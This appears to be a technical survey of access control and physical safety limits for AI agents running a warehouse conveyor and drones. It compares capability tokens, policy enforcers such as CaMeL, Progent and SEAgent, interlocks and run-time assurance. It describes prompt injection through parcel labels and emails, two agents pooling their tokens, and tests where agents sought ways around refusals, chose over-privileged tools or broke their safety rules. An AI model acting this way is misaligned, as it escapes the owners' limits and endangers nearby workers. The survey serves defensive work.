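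The evaluation compares written specifications and doesn't test running systems. Its requirements largely follow an earlier account of what people need when they share access, and several describe what capability systems were designed to do. KYA-OS also comes from a working group of the same foundation, though the evaluation criticizes it. The scorecard leaves out Biscuit, AIP and AATs, so it can't show which of the newer formats is best.

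AAuth, one OAuth author's alternative, does not require authority to narrow. When one agent calls another through AAuth, the second can receive authority that the first lacked, because a server judges each request against the overall task. AAuth's specification argues that this is more flexible than requiring each grant to fit inside the last. The warehouse example gives that view some support, since an inspection sub-agent that finds a blocked aisle may need help from a maintenance agent with greater powers. But the server must judge each request correctly, and a hostile label could make an improper request look like part of the task. Under a narrowing rule, the sub-agent could never obtain more authority than the orchestrator had.

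The evaluation also rejects rules that forbid an agent from delegating further. An agent can always forward another agent's requests or share its key, so a ban may just hide the delegation. AATs and AIP both let the owner set a maximum chain length, but setting it too low carries the same risk. Niyikiza warns that agents unable to derive a narrower token may reuse a broad one. Still, each delegation adds an agent whose decisions the owner has to trust, and a generous maximum at least limits their number.

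### Stolen tokens and keys

Macaroons are bearer tokens, and developers commonly use Biscuit tokens the same way. Zagidulin and Caballero consider bearer tokens especially dangerous with agents because tokens often end up in logs and in the text a model reads. Attenuation reduces the damage a stolen token can do. A thief with the sub-agent's token could fly only drone 3, up to 20 metres, for at most 10 minutes, whereas the orchestrator's token would expose all four drones for up to an hour.

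AATs require proof of possession, so copying one is not enough to use it. AIP's tokens are described as "invocation-bound", but Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't stop an attacker from replaying it before it expires. The connection has to prevent this.

When an agent presents an AAT chain, it hands over the parent tokens as well as its own. On the OAuth mailing list, Neil Madden asked what would stop the last agent in the chain from using one of those broader tokens. The recipient of a macaroon, by contrast, never gets the fingerprint needed to undo a restriction. Niki Niyikiza replied that each AAT is bound to its holder's key, so the sub-agent can't use the orchestrator's token without the orchestrator's key. The orchestrator keeps its own token because it may need to divide work among several sub-agents. If a thief steals the orchestrator's key, the narrow grants to the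 sub-agents are no protection, because the thief can use the orchestrator's full authority until the token expires or the owner revokes it.

### Broad grants and permitted harm

Narrowing can only reduce the authority first granted, and it isn't automatic. An AAT that names a tool without limiting its arguments permits every use of that tool. An agent may also pass on a token with the same authority as its own, and the chain will still be valid. If the owner gives the orchestrator control of every drone for 24 hours and the orchestrator passes all of it to each sub-agent, every signature will be correct, but the tokens will have added almost no protection.

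In many designs, the orchestrator that chooses the narrower grant is a language model. Niyikiza points out that a misdirected agent can narrow a token in a way that suits an attacker. For example, a hostile message might lead the orchestrator to give a sub-agent access to drone 4, which is next to a worker, when the task needed drone 3. The new grant fits inside the old one, so the ground station would accept it. A fixed rule outside the model could choose the drone instead, at least for routine inspections.

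Even a narrow token permits some harmful acts. The sub-agent may fly drone number 3 to 15 metres even if somebody is standing there. It may also do so fifty times, because AATs don't limit how often or in what order an agent uses its permissions. An agent whose token covers several objects can still become a confused deputy, because text on a parcel label could steer it from one permitted drone to another.

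### Agents that pool their tokens

Suppose one sub-agent may take photographs with drone 3 and another may send files to customers. Neither can send a drone's photographs outside the company on its own, but the first can pass them to the second. If the agents hold tokens t₁ and t₂, together they have at least the authority

C(t₁) ∪ C(t₂)

The ground station and the mail server each receive a valid request, so neither rejects it. Proof of possession doesn't help, because each agent uses its own key. Prakash says AIP does not prevent such cooperation, although the record of delegations may help investigators trace it.

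If both tokens came from the same orchestrator, there is some protection, because their combined permissions can't exceed the orchestrator's own. This is a good reason not to give one orchestrator both private photographs and an outside connection unless its work requires them. If the tokens came from different owners, no common grant limits what the agents can do together, so somebody would have to examine the combination, for instance by checking where data came from before it leaves the building.

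### Machines that cannot check a chain

An old conveyor controller that uses basic Modbus can't receive a capability token. Small drones may have enough processing power to check one, but their messages may be too small to carry it. A MAVLink message carries at most 255 bytes of data, while Niyikiza estimates that an AAT is typically 1 to 4 kilobytes. The draft discusses a more compact encoding but leaves the details to a later document.

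Checking expiry also requires a reliable clock. A drone whose clock stopped at 9:20 would keep accepting a token that expired at 9:25, and one whose clock reset to an old date might reject every new token because its issue time would appear to be in the future.

For such machines, a gateway or ground station has to check the chain and forward an ordinary command, which doesn't carry the token's limits. An intruder who takes over the station can therefore fly all four drones, however narrow the sub-agent's token was.

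## Least privilege: choosing what an agent may do

A capability token can enforce only the limits someone has put into it. The owner should grant only the permissions each task needs, but it is often impossible to tell in advance which ones an agent will need.

### Why an agent's needs are hard to list

The compiler at Tymshare did the same job every day, so the staff could have worked out which file it needed to write to. An agent gets a different job with each request and chooses the steps itself. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, write T_q for the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request q, and count any action outside T_q as an escalation of privilege. If G is the set of actions the owner permits, the owner can make two kinds of mistake:

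- G \ T_q: the agent may take actions the task doesn't need
- T_q \ G: the agent may not take actions the task does need

Excess permissions leave room for misuse, and missing ones make the task fail. Ji and colleagues concede that T_q is often unknown in advance.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. The list includes summarizing the user's recent emails and posting the summary to a chat service, which requires more tools. One of the recent emails contains an injected request to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The legitimate and hostile instructions both arrive as email text. The agent cannot do what the user asked unless emails can widen its permissions, but then an attacker can widen them too.

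The same thing could happen in the warehouse if the shift manager asks why parcels are piling up near aisle 3. The orchestrator may only have to read the belt's status. If the belt has stopped, the orchestrator may also have to send a drone to look, and the drone's photograph may show that the belt can safely restart. The photograph may also show a parcel label with a hostile instruction on it.

### How broad permissions are in practice

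The best figures on excess permissions mostly cover software other than AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that automate work on code), 99.8% of which had more privileges than they needed. It also cites a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Some unused permissions are necessary, since an emergency account may sit idle for years, but such cases hardly explain why 99% went unused.

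Tests also show that agents tend to choose broader permissions than they need. In one study that the same paper cites, 11 agents faced 544 scenarios, and 6 of them chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes AuthBench, in which ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had to work out which permissions a task needed before starting it. Their answers were substantially too broad.

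Tools often have more access than their users realize. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) explains that when an MCP server, which supplies tools to agents, runs on the user's computer, it has that computer's ordinary file permissions, whatever the approval prompt said about the call. The researchers examined 4,806 servers and flagged 787 (16.4%) that could work with files although their category didn't suggest it. This screen is coarse, because many of those servers have a good reason to save files. *MCP-38* (2026) describes how excess permissions build up when developers request them for new features and never give them back after dropping those features.

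Removing a permission safely requires knowing who uses it and why. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and Strata, an identity-software vendor, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Strata sells products for this problem, so the figure calls for some caution.

### Permissions by role, by task and by action

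An owner can decide what an agent may do when setting it up, when a request arrives or before each command.

| Permission set for | Example for the orchestrator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A role | May start and stop the belt at any time | Covers every task the role might ever involve |
| A task | May start the belt during this parcel run, for 20 minutes | The task's needs may change partway through |
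| An action | May start the belt now, because the run needs it and the belt is clear | Every command needs a check, and some need a person |

Role permissions are the easiest to manage, and large cloud services rely on them. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for running agents, where each agent runs under a role with permissions for particular actions. The service checks permissions on every call, which is a strength. But the role doesn't record the user's task, and when one agent calls another, the call uses the role's permissions rather than a narrower set granted for the job.

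For task permissions, Surapani and colleagues propose an "authorization envelope", a machine-readable list of the permitted operations, objects, recipients, time window and number of delegations. A person or a program has to translate the manager's request into that list. If a model does it, an ambiguous or manipulated request can produce an envelope that is too broad.

Granting permission one action at a time suits tasks whose access needs become clear only as the work proceeds. The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification supports a version of this, in which an agent starts with a narrow grant and its software can request more if a server refuses a call for insufficient scope. This covers only the connection between the agent's software and the server, and the server still gets no information about what task the call serves.

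An owner can combine all three, so that a command has to pass every one of them:

G = G_role ∩ G_task ∩ G_action

The role then sets an outer limit that no request can exceed, and the narrower grants reduce the excess within it.

### One command at the enforcement point

Suppose the warehouse's owner writes the following policy for the orchestrator.

| Request | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the belt's status | Allow |
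| Stop the belt | Allow |
| Start the belt | Allow if the current task moves parcels, the belt is clear and no outside text prompted the request; otherwise ask the shift manager |
| Change the belt's speed | Forbid |
| Load a new program into the PLC | Forbid |
| Anything else | Block |

When the orchestrator tries to start the belt:

1. The model proposes a call to the "start" tool with the belt's number as its argument.
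2. The enforcement point looks up the rules for that tool. In Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, "forbid" rules come before "allow" rules, and a call that matches no rule fails.
3. It checks the arguments. The belt's number must be one that the orchestrator controls, and the call must not contain anything extra, such as a speed.
4. It checks the conditions, using a sensor for the belt and the system's own record of the task. It does not ask the model whether they hold.
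5. It allows the call, blocks it or sends it to the shift manager.
6. It records the task, the chain of grants, the arguments, the rule that applied, the sources that influenced the request and the outcome. Surapani and colleagues recommend linking each entry to the previous one with a fingerprint, so that later tampering shows.

When Progent blocks a call, its default message gives the reason and tells the agent to "try other tools or arguments". This helps an office assistant finish its work, but in the break-ins and the MegaCorp tests, agents looked for ways around refusals. For an agent running a conveyor, a safer message would say to stop and report the problem.

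The policy has separate rules for reading the belt's state and changing it because mistakes in each have different consequences. If the enforcement point wrongly refuses a status request, a drone may cross a moving belt that the sub-agent treats as stopped. If it wrongly allows a start, the belt may injure somebody.

Reading is not always harmless, though. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) checks the destination even when a tool only fetches a web page, because contacting an address an attacker chose is itself an action. Reading can also bring hostile text into the agent's context, so Surapani and colleagues propose that an agent lose its automatic permission to make changes once it reads untrusted material. After the orchestrator reads the text on a parcel label, its next start command would need fresh approval. A status reading from the PLC would not trigger this, since it contains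 only a few fixed values.

### Where the check can sit

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point.

| Location | What the check can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The proposed tool and arguments | Calls that take another path; the machine's state |
| In the software that runs the agents | The task, earlier steps and sub-agents | Anything outside that software |
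| In a wrapper around a tool | The exact arguments | Earlier steps; hidden side effects of the tool |
| At a gateway or tool server | The machine, the command and the token | Often the task and any hostile text behind the command |
| In the sandbox or operating system | Files, network connections and programs | The purpose of a permitted connection |
| At the machine or service itself | The requested operation and the object | Often everyone in the chain except the last sender |

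A check close to the model has more information about the task but is less able to stop a command. If a parcel label leads the orchestrator to start the belt, the software that runs the agents can record that the orchestrator read the label before sending the command. A gateway in front of the PLC receives only an ordinary start command with a valid token. But if the inspection sub-agent has its own connection to the PLC, its commands can bypass the agents' software, and only the gateway can stop them.

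Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. The agents' software could label each command with the task and the sources of the request, and the gateway could refuse any command without those labels. The recommendation is sensible, but it rests on reasoning about one hypothetical attack. They did not measure how often each layer would stop real attacks, or how much extra work it takes to keep several sets of rules consistent.

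### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which makes an agent plan its actions before it reads anything untrusted. A privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program of tool calls. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts whatever the program needs, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the owner's policy before every call.

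Suppose the manager asks for a list of damaged labels in aisle 3. The program would fly a drone, pass the photographs to the quarantined model and return the model's answer. A label that reads "start the conveyor" might make the list wrong, but it couldn't start the belt, because the program contains no start command. The protection is weaker if the program stops the belt when the aisle is blocked. Untrusted text on a label could then trigger that branch by leading the quarantined model to report a blockage that doesn't exist, though it still couldn't add a new branch to the program.

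Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks with hostile instructions planted in the material. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". Later tests strongly support the claim about stopping attacks, but not the one about task performance.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the AgentDojo benchmark for teams of agents and tested five models. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark couldn't show any benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 is immune, because a large competition found successful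 attacks against every frontier model it tested.

The few remaining attacks all crossed from one agent to another. The orchestrator put text from a tool into its instructions for a sub-agent, whose privileged model then treated it as a legitimate request. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, any team of two or more agents with an untrusted tool loses the guarantee, even if every member has it individually. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and marks where the data came from. No attack succeeded against it, but its interpreter can miss some indirect influences of untrusted data, so the current software doesn't fully deliver the guarantee. Ilia Shumailov helped create both CaMeL and multi-CaMeL, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the test.

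On a benchmark of maintenance tasks for industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent learned partway through a task that it needed an action its plan didn't contain.

### Progent: written rules for tool calls

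Progent lets the agent read first and plan as it goes, but checks every tool call against written rules. A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as new information arrives. Let P be the current policy, P′ the proposed one, and A(P) the set of calls that P allows. Progent applies the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, makes this comparison. Any change that would allow something new needs approval. A hostile email can therefore get the model to propose a broader policy, but the policy can't take effect unnoticed.

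With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The agent did about as much useful work as before on both.

Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by setting the system to approve every expansion automatically, so the solver blocked nothing and these headline figures provide little evidence about it. The results show that GPT-4o wrote fairly good rules. A policy that stayed fixed after the first request allowed 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion.

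*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies and doesn't cover attacks on what an agent writes. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. If a label causes the sub-agent to photograph the wrong shelf in the right aisle, no Progent rule applies.

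### Mandatory access control between agents

Under mandatory access control, an owner or administrator sets rules that ordinary users and programs cannot change. Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a version for AI agents. It labels each tool by what it affects (local data, an outside service or the physical world), what it does (read, write or execute) and how sensitive it is. It also marks agents and data sources as trusted or unverified. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of where information came from and where it went, and its rules apply to whole paths through the graph.

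In a worked example, a web browser agent from an unverified source sends a hidden instruction to a trusted agent that controls a smart lock. The lock agent is allowed to open the door, but SEAgent blocks the command because its path starts at an unverified agent and ends at a highly sensitive tool. This addresses the confused deputy problem, since the lock agent's own permission is no longer enough to open the door.

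In the warehouse, the owner could label "read belt status" as a physical read with low sensitivity and "start belt" as a physical action with high sensitivity. A rule could then block any path from a drone's camera to the start command, even if the message passed through several other agents. The rule would also block a legitimate restart after a drone had confirmed that the belt was clear, so the owner would need to add an exception or have a person approve it.

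SEAgent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to zero. On a separate benchmark of ordinary tasks, it got 68.29% of tool calls right, compared with 72.97% for an unprotected agent. In another version of that benchmark, it wrongly blocked none of the tasks that used one or two tools and only two (5.13%) of those that used more.

There is much less evidence on teams of agents. The smart lock is a single case study, and Ji and colleagues turned off the labels and rules when they measured how well teams worked, so that test can't show whether the rules block legitimate cooperation. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, and a user can make a permanent exception from a prompt. An owner who wants firm limits on machines should disable permanent exceptions and block actions by default. The design also assumes that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them.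 If the orchestrator started the belt on its own initiative after reading only trusted data, none of SEAgent's standard rules would apply.

### How the designs held up in later tests

Xu and colleagues tested several defences on 15 models with openly available weights, 13 of them small enough to run on modest hardware. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that work through a shell, a text interface for running commands.

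| Test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the defence | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Xu and colleagues | 16.66% → 0.14% | 50.2% → 27.2% of tasks under attack |
| Progent, Xu and colleagues | 16.66% → 4.85% | 50.2% → 40.6% of tasks under attack |
| CaMeL, *The Devil is in the Context* | 17.5% → 2.5% | 27.5% with CaMeL |
| CaMeL-style control, *INFUSE* | No clear reduction | Smaller loss than with Progent |
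| Progent, *INFUSE* | No clear reduction | 64–75% lower on three of four models |

CaMeL's security held up well outside the shell, but it consistently reduced useful work. In *The Devil is in the Context*, PromptArmor, a detector that uses a model to look for injected text, kept useful work at 90%, much higher than CaMeL did, but let 7.5% of attacks through. All the percentages in that test are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the security gap between PromptArmor and CaMeL may be two attacks. A detector also can't guarantee security, because it may fail to recognize an attack.

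The *INFUSE* results are the most discouraging, though they apply only to the researchers' own adaptations of the two designs. This is probably because a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything. A rule that only names the tool barely limits what the agent can do, and a rule strict enough to stop every harmful command will also stop many useful ones. A conveyor is easier to restrict because it accepts only a handful of commands, each with a clear effect. That advantage disappears if the orchestrator can also use a shell on a computer connected to the PLC.

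The lost tasks are a serious drawback of narrow permissions in an office, where a user may turn off a defence that halves what an assistant can do. They matter less for machines that do routine work. A plan for moving parcels rarely needs an unforeseen action, and if it does, the usual result is a delay until somebody approves it. Narrow permissions are a bigger problem in an emergency, when an agent may need to stop a machine for a reason its plan didn't mention. The warehouse's policy therefore always allows the orchestrator to stop the belt, but the owner of a cooling pump would need a different rule.

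### People who approve without reading

When an agent asks for more permissions, a person often has to approve the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or rejected each action themselves, some relied on a model to review the actions, and others set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

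The standing rules gave the weakest protection. The share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of every action, and 14.5 points lower than with review by a model. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved most of the overreach. A person had approved 133 of the 148 improper actions that went through.

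Each participant in that group set four rules, so the group had 35 participants, who together faced 245 improper actions. About 60% of these therefore went through. By the same calculation, roughly 40% went through even when people reviewed every action.

Fatigue alone doesn't explain this, because people who reviewed everything saw 18 prompts and still made better decisions than those with standing rules, who saw 10.9 on average. The session was too short to show what happens after months of prompts, when people seem more likely to approve without thinking. A more basic problem is that an improper action can look reasonable to someone who sees only a brief description of it.

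Surapani and colleagues suggest that an approval prompt show the exact action, its arguments and the material that led to it, and let the person approve, narrow or refuse the request. For the belt, the prompt might show the manager that the request to start came after the orchestrator read a parcel label. They would reserve such prompts for consequential actions. Progent shows that this can be practical, since only 6% of its policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. A warehouse manager who has to approve dozens of routine starts a day will probably stop reading the prompts, so the fixed conditions should handle those starts and leave only the exceptions to a person.

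### Policies that a model writes

Progent's model-written rules worked well with GPT-4o, but Xu and colleagues got much worse results with smaller models. The rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. They also blocked between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents tried to make under attack, and the share of completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 43.8% even without an attack. The rules were therefore both too broad (errors in G \ T_q) and too narrow (errors in T_q \ G).

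CaMeL also depends on a program that a model writes, but when the program was faulty, it usually failed to run and nothing happened. This affected 68% of tasks on one model. For a command to start a conveyor, failing to run is much better than letting an attack through.

Better models may not solve the problem. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, apparently because larger models followed injected instructions more often and their policies didn't offset this. The largest model in the study had 35 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for leading models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. But the AuthBench result shows that strong models also misjudge which permissions a task needs.

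Xu and colleagues' own design, CapLite, derives the rules with fixed code, which uses the words in each tool's name and description to classify whether it reads or changes something. A model plans all the changes before it reads any untrusted material, and a change goes through only if the user's request states whom or what it affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, though the designers ran this test themselves and the rules don't constrain the text of a message. Mostly because small models planned badly, agents completed only 29.0% of tasks under attack, about the same as with CaMeL. In the warehouse, CapLite would allow "start belt 1" but not "clear the backlog in aisle 3", because the second request names no belt.

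The warehouse's owner can avoid most of these errors by writing the conveyor's rules by hand, since there are only a few commands to cover. A model could still propose narrower rules for each task. Progent supports this by checking the owner's general policy before the task's policy, but the task's policy can still allow anything the general one doesn't mention. The owner therefore has to forbid speed changes and new PLC programs explicitly, not just leave them off the list of permitted actions.

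## Limits on an agent that holds valid permission

Suppose a worker opens the guard on the warehouse's conveyor to clear a jam. The worker has removed the stuck parcel but is still reaching between the rollers when the orchestrator sends a start command. The orchestrator's certificate is genuine, its token covers the belt, the command fits the current task of moving parcels, and the sensor reports a clear belt. The identity and permission checks let the command through, whether the orchestrator sent it by mistake, because of an undetected prompt injection or after an intruder took over its computer. The worker's remaining protection is a limit built into the machine that applies no matter who sends the command. The owner can withdraw the orchestrator's authority, but that only prevents later commands.

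### The same command in two conditions

In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) tested whether language models could judge commands to industrial equipment. They wrote 15 pairs of cases in which the command stayed the same but the machine's condition changed. For example, setting a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute was safe while its light curtain (a set of protective beams) was clear, but unsafe once something had interrupted a beam.

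Write V(a, x) for the correct verdict on command a when the sensors read x. In each pair, V(a, x₁) ≠ V(a, x₂). A filter that reads only the command gives the same answer both times, so it gets exactly one of the two wrong. Guessing doesn't help. If the filter gives the first correct answer with probability q, it gives the second with probability 1 − q, and the expected number of correct answers is still

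q + (1 − q) = 1

When the models weren't told the machine's condition, one allowed all 50 test cases and another denied them all. They scored 34% and 66% because the test contained more unsafe cases than safe ones, and neither got both cases in any pair right. Given the safety rules and sensor values, the four models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs. These were small models, and leading ones would probably do better with the same information, but no model can reliably solve the pairs without that information. A simple program that applied the rules solved all 15, although the researchers had used the same rules to decide the correct answers.

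### Interlocks

An interlock keeps a machine from acting unless some condition holds, and the most robust interlocks use no software. An electrician could wire a switch on the conveyor's guard into the motor's power supply, so that opening the guard cuts the power even if the PLC commands the motor to run. The worker could also padlock the main switch off and keep the key, as many maintenance rules require. No token or new PLC program can then start the motor. An interlock in the PLC's program is cheaper, but a new program can remove it.

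An interlock protects only against the conditions its designer thought of. For example, a switch that stops a machine when someone opens its guard does not protect a worker who reaches over the guard.

Limits in software can also work if the agent can't bypass or change them. *APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at a US research facility that analyses X-ray data and can also move motors. Before each movement, the server that controls the motors checks the position, the limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and the duration. The researchers gave four models 50 scenarios designed to provoke unsafe movements, using a simulated controller. None of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command. When the same rules appeared only in the models' instructions, 15 unsafe commands got through, nine of them for moves that were too large.

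The perfect score is partly due to the test's design, because the scenarios tested the limits that the code enforced. The 15 failures are more informative because they show that even strong models sometimes broke safety rules they had been given. All four models had failures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Machine limits generally protect the equipment and the people near it, but they don't ensure that the work achieves its purpose. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a real mirror-coating machine. The interlocks block the agent from any action they would block from the operators' panels, but a recipe can pass every check and still produce a poor mirror. Nobody has tested those interlocks against a deliberate attempt to defeat them.

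### Geofences and stopping distance

A drone has no guard to close, so its limits have to depend on its position and speed. A geofence is a stored boundary that the drone's own software stops it from crossing. The warehouse's owner could draw one that includes the shelves but not the area where people pack parcels. A geofence needs reliable position data, and satellite positioning is poor indoors. The boundary also has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

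Checking only the position can be too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The same reasoning applies to a drone flying towards a shelf. If d is the distance to the shelf, v the speed, b the strongest braking and τ the reaction delay, the drone can stop in time only if

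vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ d

Suppose a drone takes 0.2 seconds to start braking and then slows at 2 metres per second squared. At 3 metres per second, it travels 0.6 metres before braking and 2.25 metres while braking, for a total of 2.85 metres. At 4 metres per second, the total is 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 metres. If the shelf is 3 metres away, the slower drone stops in time and the faster one hits it, although both are inside the geofence.

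### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance enforces such a condition while the machine is operating. A common version, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

- A complex controller, which can be an AI model, normally steers the machine.
- A monitor compares the machine's state with the boundary of the safe region.
- A simple controller, which engineers have verified, takes over when the machine gets too close to that boundary.

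The same idea already protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked without detecting why the pilot had stopped flying safely, so a similar one could also intervene when a manipulated AI agent is in control.

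This approach is attractive for AI because nobody has to prove that the model is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as constraining the learned controller's authority. In principle, a developer could also replace the model without repeating the safety analysis. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), however, this holds only under certain conditions, which a widely used certification method violates. The protection is also limited by what the monitor can observe, so a monitor that tracks the drone's distance to the shelves can't protect a worker whom no sensor detects.

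The agent must also not be able to turn off the monitor. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put the AI controller and the safety functions in two isolated parts of one chip. The safe part handles the sensors and motors, so an intruder who takes over the AI's part can't command the motors directly. They tested the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, and the backup prevented faults in the AI controller from causing failures. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) found that their version kept a mobile robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

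These tests involved a few well-understood movements. A safe region is much harder to define for an orchestrator whose commands can affect a conveyor, four drones and the people around them. An owner can more easily define a separate safe region for each machine than a single region for the orchestrator.

### Triton: an attack on the safety system

Many plants have a safety system that is independent of the controllers that run the process. According to Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*, this system typically consists of sensors, a logic solver and final control elements, which bring the process to a safe state when it crosses preset limits. If a controller fails or accepts a harmful command, the safety system can still shut the process down.

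In 2017, attackers reached such a system at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that they moved from the office network through the industrial network to the safety controllers, where they installed malware called Triton. The malware gave them complete remote control of the safety system, so they could have kept it from shutting the plant down in an emergency. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

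Bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several of the safety controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. Investigators then found the malware. The shutdown was the right response, but the owner can't count on the next attacker to make the same mistakes. The attackers came back after the August attack and broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

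Triton involved no AI agent, but an agent could exploit the same weakness. A safety system limits an agent only if the agent can't change it. The FBI recommends putting safety controllers on an isolated network and sending any data that other systems need from them through a one-way gateway. It also recommends keeping the controllers in locked cabinets, carefully controlling the physical key that puts a controller into programming mode, and having an alarm for when a controller is left in that mode.

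Adding a second safety controller helps less if it is identical to the first. Suppose each controller fails to act in 1% of emergencies. If they fail independently, both would fail in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of emergencies. But if they are identical, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can use it against the other. *GURU* (2026) reports that software faults common to every copy are the main concern of this type in nuclear plants' digital controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

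### The December 2025 principles

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies say that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They recommend limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

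They also prefer one-way data flows, in which the plant sends measurements out to the AI system and the system has no standing connection back in. This protects the plant very well when the system only predicts when a bearing will fail. But an orchestrator that starts the conveyor needs a return path, so its owner has to rely on narrow permissions and interlocks instead.

The agencies want the plant to revert to traditional automation or manual operation when the AI system's performance falls below thresholds the owner has set in advance. The system should also fail "gracefully", without disrupting critical operations. The agencies warn that staff who depend on AI can lose the skills they need to run the equipment themselves. Manual fallback therefore requires regular practice, which uses some of the time the AI was meant to save.

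The principles are advice, and the agencies offer no measurements of how much each one reduces accidents. Human approval in particular needs support from other limits, because people approved most of the improper actions in Yan's experiment with standing rules. For example, a conveyor needs a guard switch that works even when the manager responsible for its safety approves the wrong command.

### Withdrawing authority

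Interlocks and geofences restrict what each command can do. To restrict how many more commands a compromised agent sends, the owner has to withdraw its authority. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, multiplies the rate of commands r by the time t for which the agent's credential keeps working:

N = r × t

Suppose an intruder takes over the orchestrator just after it receives a 10-minute token, and sends one command every two seconds. If the owner relies only on expiry, the intruder can send up to

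0.5 × 600 = 300 commands

This assumes that the server refuses to issue another token. If nobody has noticed the intruder, the orchestrator will renew its token as usual and the commands will continue.

A revocation list lets the owner act before the token expires. The server publishes the identifiers of withdrawn tokens, and the gateway fetches the list at regular intervals. If it does so every 30 seconds, the intruder can send up to

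0.5 × 30 = 15 commands

after the owner revokes the token, or about seven or eight on average if the revocation comes at a random point between checks. The 15 don't include commands sent before anyone noticed. If the owner takes four minutes to notice and revoke the token, the total since the compromise is up to

0.5 × (240 + 30) = 135 commands

At that point, the owner would gain more by detecting intruders sooner than by fetching the list more often.

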